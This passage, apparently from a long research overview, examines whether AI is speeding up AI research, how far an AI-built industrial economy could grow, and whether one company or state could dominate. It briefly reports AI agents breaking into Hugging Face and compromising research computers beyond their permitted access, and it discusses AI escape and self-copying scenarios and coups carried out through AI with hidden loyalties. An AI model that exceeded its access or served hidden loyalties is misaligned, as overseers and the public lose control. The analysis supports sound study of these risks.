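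Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so labour has to grow faster than before just to hold the new pace. Suppose efficiency and research effort both used to triple every year, with the extra effort just offsetting the harder problems. If efficiency now improves twice as fast, it rises ninefold a year, and effort must too. After six months, research effort has to be about 3.5 times what it would have been without AI, because doubling the pace takes twice the effort and the harder problems take a further 1.7 times. Research effort grows only with the square root of labour, so the labour needed has risen from four times what it would have been without AI to 12 times. After a full year it would be 36 times.

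Cotra's own estimate of the current speedup is about tenfold, which she calls very uncertain. She means that it is as if a researcher had ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. That is a larger gain than giving each researcher nine assistants, since ten people working together rarely get ten times as much done. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up this much by hiring any number of people.

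Small changes in the measured pace make a large difference to the result. The table uses Cotra's first two steps, with algorithms supplying between half and two-thirds of past progress:

| Overall pace, compared with before | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour needed at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

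METR considers every row possible. In the top row, AI has made researchers two or three times as productive, which is impressive but similar to the effect of other powerful tools. In the bottom row, AI has made the work almost unrecognisable.

### Why a faster pace may not sustain itself

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But progress can speed up greatly without becoming self-sustaining.

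Let f be the amount of further progress that each unit of progress brings by making AI more useful to researchers. If f is 0.5, one unit of progress from people and chips leads to another half unit, which leads to a quarter, and so on, adding up to two units. More generally, once the pace has settled,

pace with AI = pace without AI ÷ (1 − f)

With f at 0.5, progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, which is roughly what METR measured. But if the supply of people and chips stopped growing, progress would soon fade. The process can keep going by itself only when f reaches 1.

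METR's finding therefore fits the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that each index point raises research productivity by about 9 per cent, against a threshold of about 15 per cent. Those figures give an f of 0.6, which would allow research to go 2.5 times as fast as without AI. Cunningham and colleagues thought 9 per cent was probably a little too high, and a slightly lower figure would allow a pace close to twice as fast.

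This is only partly reassuring, because f can rise. When f is 0.75, progress is four times as fast as without AI, and when f is 0.9, it is ten times as fast. If better models raise f as quickly as they have raised staff productivity, a doubled pace might soon become a much faster one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

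The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker, and argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that it would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he thinks that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing. Naam and Cotra both believe that ideas get harder to find, but Cotra infers that AI must already be helping enormously, while Naam infers that the help won't be enough.

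Naam published his essay in September, six weeks before METR's assessment, and the two are hard to reconcile. If the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, as Naam estimates, the formula above gives an f of 0.1 to 0.2 and a speed-up of only 11 to 25 per cent. If AI caused a 1.9-fold speed-up, the loop needs to be only about twice as strong to sustain itself, or 3.5 times as strong if the right figure is 1.4. Naam could still be right if most of the acceleration had other causes, or if it was a temporary surge as researchers took up coding agents, because the formula applies only once the pace has settled. His broader conclusion, that the loop does not yet sustain itself, is consistent with METR's findings. He also says he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

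### What has changed in public

If AI is speeding up discovery, the change might also show up outside the companies. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, compares the rate of public discoveries before and after January 2026.

The clearest change is in computer security. These are the numbers of newly disclosed flaws in some widely used software:

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 so far |
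|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) |

Many of the new flaws are minor, and the number of flaws that attackers have exploited has grown much more slowly. Mathematics has probably accelerated too. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July, and AI helped resolve three problems from well-known lists of open questions.

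Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in algorithmic progress, the kind that matters most for a software intelligence explosion. They examined seven records of progress, including text compression, matrix multiplication and the time needed to train a small language model. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, with no sign that the gains are accelerating. Only one change to its main code is credited to a language model, and that change made the program 0.6 per cent faster. In the contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI has been credited with five improvements, a fairly small share of the total.

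Companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret, and Anthropic deliberately limits how much its public Fable 5 model helps with building frontier language models. But people outside the companies have also spent heavily on AI for these public contests, without a surge like the one in security. Cunningham and Rush suggest other explanations, including that more was spent on finding security flaws, or that the contest problems suit language models less well.

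Even a large algorithmic discovery may have a small effect on the whole process. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system made one important part of the Gemini models' software 23 per cent faster, which cut their training time by 1 per cent. A company needs many such improvements, spread over most of the work, to double its rate of progress.

### Why staff estimates may be too high

Cotra found some support for her tenfold estimate in informal reports from Anthropic staff, who say internal models make them about 12 times as productive. METR has given reasons to doubt numbers like this. In an experiment in early 2025, software developers overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its broad answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing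 response as a "no".

Gains in speed can also overstate how much AI helps, because people use it for work they would not otherwise have done. A researcher may use AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but would never have spent a week on it. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but only a 1.4- to twofold gain in the value of their work, depending on the question. METR's own employees, who know the earlier experiment well, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

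The same doubt applies to counts of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa, a METR researcher, argued that on standard economic assumptions this implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' productivity. Some of his colleagues disagreed. One reader replied that easier coding lets a team test more ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

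Controlled trials avoid some of these problems but have become harder to run. METR (2026) found that developers were holding back tasks from a trial because they might have to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. Leaving out such tasks makes AI look less useful than it is.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gets round this by giving everyone AI but varying the model. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for fine-tuning a language model run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. That is a large gain from one newer model, but the trial covered a single task with an easily measured result, and it didn't test the separate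 skill of choosing which tasks are worth doing.

### Research that AI can't yet do well

Epoch AI tested a wider range of skills by giving models its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

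In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

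Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra in this test, although the two are almost level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's main measure is a version of that index, so even if index scores start rising twice as fast, AI may not be getting better at research twice as fast. The index could overstate or understate the models' research ability, but their weakness at judging ideas suggests that it overstates it.

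A test closer to AI research supports the same conclusion. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test used only one human method for comparison, and models might do better on another.

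These failures are compatible with METR's result, because people at AI companies still choose the ideas. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. High-level planning was only a tiny part of the agents' output, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments than ever, but the company also had much more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures do, as the parts of research that are hardest to automate take up more of people's time.

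METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But some Anthropic researchers described "signs of life", which they took to mean that such contributions could come soon.

### AI 2027 compared with events

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the scenario, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, three times as fast in January 2027 and four times as fast in March 2027, when AI surpasses the company's best programmers. Superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027.

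Mowshowitz judges that events are several months ahead of the scenario, but whether they are depends on which of METR's estimates is right. Those estimates cover all progress while the scenario's figures cover algorithms alone, so a fair comparison needs Cotra's conversion. If overall progress is twice as fast, algorithms are improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which puts October 2026 close to the scenario's level for January 2027. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, algorithms are improving 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which is nearer to the scenario's level for early 2026.

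In computer security, events have also moved faster than in the scenario. In the story, OpenBrain's safety team realises in January 2027 that its newest model could hack into other computers and copy itself there if it escaped. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and compromised some of OpenAI's own research computers, although they did not set up independent copies of themselves.

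The forecast was too optimistic about some earlier steps. It predicted that coding agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by mid-2025, but the best models that summer scored about 75 per cent. It also predicted that the January 2027 model would choose research directions as well as a below-average scientist at the company. Epoch's tests suggest that public models in late 2026 were still some way from that, though companies may have better unreleased ones. Naam argues that real research has proved harder than the scenario assumed.

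The scenario's most important forecast, which can't be tested yet, is that AI will go from speeding up algorithmic progress fourfold in March 2027 to speeding it up hundreds of times by the end of that year. An accurate forecast for 2026 would make this more believable, but a feedback loop with an f of about 0.5 could produce similar results in 2026 without ever leading to runaway growth.

Competition between companies has been closer than in the story, where OpenBrain leads its American rivals by three to nine months. Mantell and Stewart reported in October 2026 that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that Google was closer to them than at any time since February.

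## From faster research to a transformed physical economy

Suppose an AI system designs a much better solar panel. Engineers everywhere could have the drawings within hours, but nobody would have more electricity until someone had mined the materials, built a factory and put up the panels. Superhuman software could quickly improve anything that consists of information, such as programs, proofs and legal advice, but it could improve houses, medicines and power stations only as fast as people or machines could build and test them.

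The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. A software intelligence explosion could therefore begin and end while most factories, farms and roads stayed the same.

### Three loops with different delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops that could produce better AI or more of it. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and training data, using existing chips. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Existing factories then produce better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run new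 factories, so the number of chips grows too.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | 50% | a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | many months to refit factories and print chips | 65% | a millionfold |
| Chip production | years to build factories | 80% | 100,000-fold |

The numbers are very rough, and the percentages leave out regulation and war, but it is striking that the slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate. Better algorithms get harder to find, but if robots can do every job in chipmaking, twice as many robots can build twice as many factories. If the robots also improve, output more than doubles. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 90 per cent with all three loops running.

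They consider a takeoff lasting minutes or days very unlikely because training a model takes months. In one scenario they find plausible, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, so AI becomes far superhuman only after a long period of building chips and factories. In another, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to build factories so quickly that progress hardly pauses.

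### A century of progress in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts a century's technological progress in under a decade, based on a calculation about research effort. Over the past century, research effort has grown by about 4 per cent a year. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, this produces productivity growth of 1.25 per cent a year. For technology to advance ten times as fast, research effort must first jump about 21-fold rather than tenfold, because extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. It must then grow by 40 per cent a year to keep up with harder problems, a further 29-fold rise over ten years. The total increase is about 620-fold.

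MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could easily supply that much. Their conservative case starts when AI research effort matches that of all human researchers, and assumes it then grows fivefold a year. After ten years it has grown about ten-million-fold, enough for more than 300 years of progress at the old rate. They accept that experiments and equipment would slow research, but even if a century of progress took 10,000 times the effort, AI would still supply about a thousand times what was needed.

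That margin depends on thinking being able to replace equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a weight of 70 per cent and laboratories 30 per cent, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the elasticity were 0.5 and the laboratories didn't grow, even unlimited thinking could raise research effort only 3.3-fold, far short of 620-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve experiments and simulations, and also to give companies a strong reason to build more laboratories. Simulations would help most in fields that people already understand well. In other fields, the pace would depend on how fast robots and builders could add laboratories.

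### Robots that build robots

Factories can make more lathes but not the machinists to run them. If robots and AI did nearly all the work, industry could produce its own workforce. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the growth that would follow an "industrial explosion".

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast industry could grow, and a series called *The AI Industrial Explosion* sets out the calculations. Binder starts with US government tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He adds how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out. He then uses a method devised by John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that can grow fastest if they reinvest everything they make. In the simplest case, with one industry, equipment worth $100 might make another $60 of equipment a year after repairs and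 materials. If each new machine starts work at once, the stock of equipment doubles in about 14 months.

Binder replaces workers with $30,000 robots and the computers to run them. A robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. He then adds other costs and delays one at a time:

| Included in the calculation | Doubling time at today's working hours | Doubling time with factories running day and night |
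|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Dearer mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

None of these rows depends on new technology beyond AI and robots that can do the work. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would also be pointless without workers to run them.

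After AGI arrived, the economy would need time before it could double every year, because it makes too few machines today. The second part of the series models this transition. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, but electricity output takes about four years to double, even though the model assumes that AI can already do all the work and that investment goes where it helps growth most. The next doubling takes roughly two more years.

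The third part shortens the eventual doubling time to between four and eight months by dropping offices, building cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and reviving older production methods that used more workers and less equipment. This estimate is more speculative because nobody has tried to run a modern economy on a mix of methods from 1947 and 2017.

One reader of the first part argued that factories for the most advanced chips are so complex and slow to build that they could become the bottleneck after a few doublings. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment needed, though he hadn't examined them in detail. Chips could still limit growth if nothing can replace them, but older kinds might be good enough for many robots.

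The calculation also does not show whether anyone will build such an economy. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder thought the analysis showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was. That is fair, because the tables record what industries need and leave out what voters, investors and governments will want. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly warn that such forecasts apply economic models outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

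### Room for growth on Earth

In a 2024 interview on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman explained why an AI economy would use so much energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a cent's worth of electricity could run one for about five hours. If AI became equally efficient, a cent could buy medical advice or research that now costs hundreds of dollars, and companies would rush to build more chips and power stations. He expected robots to follow and thought the whole machine economy might double every few months, since some living things copy themselves in days.

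Present hardware needs more power than a brain. On the central estimate in Binder's series, matching a brain takes about a thirtieth of a 12-kilowatt server, or 400 watts. That costs four cents an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The estimate could be a hundred times too low, but even then the electricity would cost only $4 an hour. Shulman's argument therefore still holds if the efficiency estimate is far off, provided that AI can do the work.

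Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* puts world energy use at 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts), which agrees with energy statistics of roughly 600 exajoules a year, or 19 terawatts. The upper limit on energy from sunlight is far more than the world uses. Sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre above the atmosphere, and the Earth's disc covers about 127 trillion square metres, so the planet intercepts some 173,000 terawatts. It reflects about 30 per cent and absorbs the remaining 120,000 terawatts or so.

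Energy use could grow 6,000-fold (120,000 divided by 20) before reaching the limit. That is between 12 doublings, which multiply it by 4,096, and 13, which multiply it by 8,192. Growth would reach the limit in under 13 years at one doubling a year, or in nearly four centuries at 2.3 per cent a year.

No economy could use all that sunlight, and several limits would apply sooner:

| Limit | Energy use | Doublings from today |
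|---|---|---|
| Today's solar designs use up the known and estimated copper | about 240 terawatts | 3.6 |
| Heat from nuclear power warms the Earth as much as doubled carbon dioxide | 2,000 terawatts | 6.6 |
| Solar panels cover all land | 6,000 terawatts | 8.2 |
| All absorbed sunlight | 120,000 terawatts | 12.6 |

Copper looks like the tightest limit, but it is also the easiest to get round. A solar plant contains about 5.5 tonnes per megawatt of capacity, and MacAskill and Moorhouse count 6.6 billion tonnes in reserves, other known deposits and estimated undiscovered ones. That would be enough for 1,200 terawatts of capacity, about a fifth of which would be delivered on average because of night and cloud. The fourth part of Binder's series describes thin plastic panels, designed to last a year, that would need about 0.9 tonnes of copper per megawatt actually delivered. The same copper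 could then make enough panels to cover all the land, although reserves of iodine and caesium would run short at about 100 terawatts unless engineers found other sources or changed the design.

Heat is harder to avoid, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Nuclear or fusion plants producing 2,000 terawatts would add about 3.9 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. That is roughly the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C. Solar panels add less, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway, but dark panels on pale desert still add some. Burning fossil fuels would change the climate long before this direct heating mattered.

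Solar power needs land instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that energy use could rise 100-fold by capturing the sunlight on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts, but that would require converting nearly all of it into usable energy. To supply that much, panels in sunny places that deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre, as in Binder's design, would have to cover about 50 million square kilometres, a third of all land. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* allows for a 3,000-fold rise from solar power on Earth, which would take half of all the sunlight the planet absorbs. The earlier table's estimate that chip production could grow 100,000-fold relies on this figure, so it is probably much too high for an economy that doesn't cover the oceans with solar panels.

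Even six or seven doublings would make energy use about 100 times what it is now. So although physical limits are a good reason to doubt that growth could continue forever, they give little reason to doubt that it could be extremely fast for a decade.

### If organisations set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the economy to change much more slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and reorganising work around those products, and they expect the last stage to take decades. Electricity did little for factory productivity for nearly forty years after the first power stations opened. Owners had replaced their steam engines with electric motors, but saw large gains only after they redesigned whole factories and retrained workers.

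Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, though they don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They still think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

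The main reply is that new firms could bypass the slow ones. A new factory with AI managers and robot workers has no old layout to tear out and no staff to retrain. Shulman expects companies run entirely by AI to be faster and cheaper than those that wait for human decisions, and to drive the slower companies out of business. In a simple model from Binder's second part, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13 per cent of national output into a fully automated sector, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1 per cent. A few investors could therefore start the process even if nearly everybody else ignored it.

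This reply is strong for a factory that makes parts for other factories, but weaker for a hospital or a bank, where regulators, courts and customers can insist on waiting. Even the factory needs land, planning permission and a connection to the grid. Binder argues that if one country refuses, another will accept and grow far richer. But that country would also need advanced chips, which depend on suppliers in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, any of which could refuse to sell.

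The reply also depends on AI being able to run a company. Choosing a product, judging a supplier and noticing that a plan has failed are open-ended tasks, and Epoch AI found in tests that the best public models still fall short at such tasks. Until AI can do them reliably, a new firm will need people for them and will move partly at those people's speed.

The two views predict different things once AI and robots can do nearly all the work at a competitive price:

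| What to watch | If machines can quickly build more machines | If organisations set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery and metals | output doubles within months | output grows by a few per cent a year |
| Robots | tens of millions within about four years | sales rise only as firms redesign their work |
| New AI-run firms | they soon take most of the market from older rivals | they wait for the same permits and customers |
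| Investment | rises from under a fifth of output to 40 per cent or more | stays near its usual share |

Machine-tool orders would be a better early sign than national income or electricity use, because machinery grows first in Binder's model. If machinery output were still growing by 3 per cent a year five years after firms could buy AI that ran a factory unaided, Narayanan and Kapoor would have the better case. Slow growth today doesn't favour either side, because both expect it while AI still needs people to run the factory.

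## Could one company or state come to dominate?

If machines could build more machines, the country that started first might end up with most of the world's economy without going to war or breaking a treaty. This would give it a decisive strategic advantage. Tom Davidson examined this route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), but he looked only at the economics, not at whether other countries would use force to stop that country.

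### Growing faster by being bigger

If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, one that starts 11 per cent larger stays 11 per cent larger. Davidson expects AI to change this once countries can spend their output on more AI workers and robots. A larger economy could add them faster, so its growth rate would rise with its size.

Suppose two economies both follow dA/dt = A², where A is now the size of the economy. The leader starts at 1.0 and the follower at 0.9. After time t, an economy that started at A₀ has grown to A₀/(1 − A₀t):

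| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader ÷ follower | Same ratio if growth were exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.64 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.74 | 2.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8.26 | 12 | 1.11 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 8.92 | 112 | 1.11 |

In this equation the percentage growth rate is proportional to A. At first the leader grows only slightly faster than the follower, but by time 0.9 it is growing more than twice as fast.

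The follower is on the same path as the leader, 0.11 units of time behind, or about 13 months if one unit is ten years. Once the leader hit a ceiling, its 12-fold lead would therefore last little more than a year, unless the leader had used it to gain something permanent.

### What could hold the leader back

The calculation assumes that the two economies do not trade or share inventions. If they traded freely and shared every invention, both growth rates would depend on their combined size, and the ratio would stay at 1.11. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country, or a group of countries trading together, needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest of the world.

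He thinks the United States could reach that level through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he says a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. A share of 25 per cent cannot itself rise eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the country's share would be about 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

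However, no country makes everything it needs, least of all advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with 60 per cent of the world economy would still have 60 per cent, and might accept a short slump in return for lasting dominance. It might also separate its economy gradually, or use the threat to get better terms of trade. Assuming equal losses favours the leader. If its output fell to a third and everyone else's fell only to two-thirds, its share would drop from 60 to 43 per cent, and the rest of the world would start to outgrow it.

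Davidson takes copying more seriously than any other objection. The leader has to discover each new technology, while others can buy the product and take it apart, hire the people who made it, or steal the plans. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, even the published graph of its performance made similar systems easier to build.

Trade would also spread the technology. American AI companies could sell large amounts of cognitive work, but most of the world's factories and factory workers are outside the United States. An American AI might therefore direct workers in a German factory as they build the first advanced robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies, which might then lose the customers to Chinese competitors.

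Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. He thinks a group of allies is most likely to make that effort, extending current chip export controls so that the group outgrows authoritarian countries. Several governments would still share power within such a group. Its members might also hesitate, because if 51 of 100 equal economies can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold the group together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

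A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90 per cent of world output claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's energy, its rivals could later copy all its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy. A claim in proportion to its economy would only preserve dominance it already had. To gain dominance this way, a country with perhaps 60 per cent of world output would have to claim nearly all the energy, and Davidson leaves open whether being first would allow this. Its rivals would have strong reasons to interfere before it finished.

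### Could a company do it?

A company would find it easier than a country to keep its secrets and refuse unwise sales, because it is better coordinated, but it would start much smaller. In Davidson's scenario, the company first has to gain a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It must then build more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else owns, before a rival catches up.

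Davidson puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion would need nearly nine doublings to overtake it. If its machines copied themselves every month, that would take under nine months. Davidson estimates a doubling time of one year for the period just after AGI. At that rate it would take almost nine years, and the company would need to keep its monopoly throughout. He originally thought monthly copying was unlikely, but later added that it was more plausible if the company already had the far better AI that a software intelligence explosion might produce.

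As Christiano had pointed out, a government might also seize the assets of a firm that was growing so powerful.

### Weapons and coups

Many people who expect one power to win think it would do so by military means. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. On this view, AI first takes over AI research, so that even a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its AI to develop military capabilities, such as huge swarms of drones, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's forces, or defences that stop nuclear missiles. Finally, it uses these capabilities, or the threat of them, to shut down every other AI programme.

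Each step could fail even if the one before it succeeded. A lead in research grows only if rivals can't copy it, and a drone still has to be built after it is designed. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote in 2025 that the only country with superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". But several of today's states could destroy the leader's cities, which the Aztecs had no means of doing to Spain.

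A small group could also take over a country from within. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. Anyone trying to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and police to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or expose the plot. AI could remove this safeguard by doing their jobs.

Replacing people with obedient AI might make a plot much easier to keep secret. Suppose each person involved has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. A plot involving 500 people would have less than a 1 per cent chance of staying secret, while one involving ten people and an obedient AI workforce would have about a 90 per cent chance.

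Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described three ways a person or small group could use AI to take power. A head of state or company boss might openly have AI systems built to be loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Someone might hide such a loyalty in systems that the army and civil service later adopt. Or a few people might keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons. To prevent this, they recommended building AI systems that refuse illegal orders, having outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and giving several separate institutions access to the best systems.

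Such a coup would give its leaders control of only one country. But that country could then outgrow the rest of the world more easily, because a ruler whose AI systems ran the government and much of the economy could forbid the foreign sales that Davidson expects to spread new technology. A coup also wouldn't require a very fast takeoff or superintelligence. AI that could replace soldiers and officials would be enough, even if it took twenty years to develop.

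### A world government by accident or by design

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI might become the government of the world without anyone planning it. The people running the project decide whose instructions its AI will follow. If the AI then improves very quickly and nobody intervenes in time, those people will control an AI stronger than every army, and they will decide whether to hand power back.

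Forethought considers a company less likely to come to dominate than a national project or a coalition, because the company's government can watch it and step in. A national project has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold essential chipmaking parts until they got a copy of the AI. A coalition that included all the important chip suppliers would be harder to stop.

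Forethought thinks the best response to this possibility would be a temporary coalition of democratic governments, with a set date for renegotiating its terms. If one member turned authoritarian, the others could resist it. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, because if votes followed population, a country could gain control by creating millions of digital citizens. The shares would be unequal, because with one vote per country, about 100 small states would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The coalition would give non-member countries a large part of the benefits and promise to respect their sovereignty.

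The case for leaving out most of the world is weaker. It relies on counting people in powers of ten, which makes the step from one ruler to a hundred million voters far bigger than the step from there to eight billion. That may be a fair way to measure the variety of moral views in a government, but not fairness to the billions left out, who would have no vote in a body that could overrule their own governments. Forethought replies that the United States would probably refuse to join a fully global project. It also cites a survey of 24 countries, in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join.

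### Sabotage, chips and nuclear weapons

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in a 2025 paper that a state which saw a rival heading for dominance would sabotage the rival's AI project, by hacking it or, if that failed, by attacking its data centres. Since every major power could do this, they expected each to hold back from seeking dominance, much as nuclear powers avoid attacking one another. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

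This kind of deterrence works only if a state can see what its rival is doing, recognise the dangerous moment and do enough damage in time, and if the rival believes the state would attack. Assessing the abilities of an AI system inside a company's computers is harder than counting missiles. Faster AI progress makes deterrence harder still, because it shortens the delay an attack causes. If an attack destroys half of a project's computers, the project makes up the loss once its software is twice as efficient, which takes a year if efficiency doubles every year but only a month if it doubles every month.

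Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's AI project. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over research that looks harmless, particularly while politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they think either country might take the risk if it could see that the other's AI was improving explosively, noting that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. The threat of attack is therefore weakest early on, when sabotage would be easiest, and may not become strong until it is too late.

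Nuclear weapons protect a state that has fallen behind in everything else. To disarm it, an attacker would have to find its submarines and mobile launchers, destroy nearly all of them at once and shoot down any missiles the rest fired. If a country has 400 warheads and the attacker stops 99 per cent of them, four still explode. Some analysts fear that superhuman AI could make such an attack succeed. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence's attempt. Nobody can test either view. This uncertainty probably discourages leaders from attacking, but it could also make a weaker state quicker to fire in a crisis, for fear of losing its weapons.

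Chips give other countries leverage over whoever leads in AI. A large share of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A war there could interrupt the supply to everyone, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make such a war more likely. A leader with enough chips in its data centres could keep improving its software for a while but would struggle to expand.

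### How far ahead the leaders are

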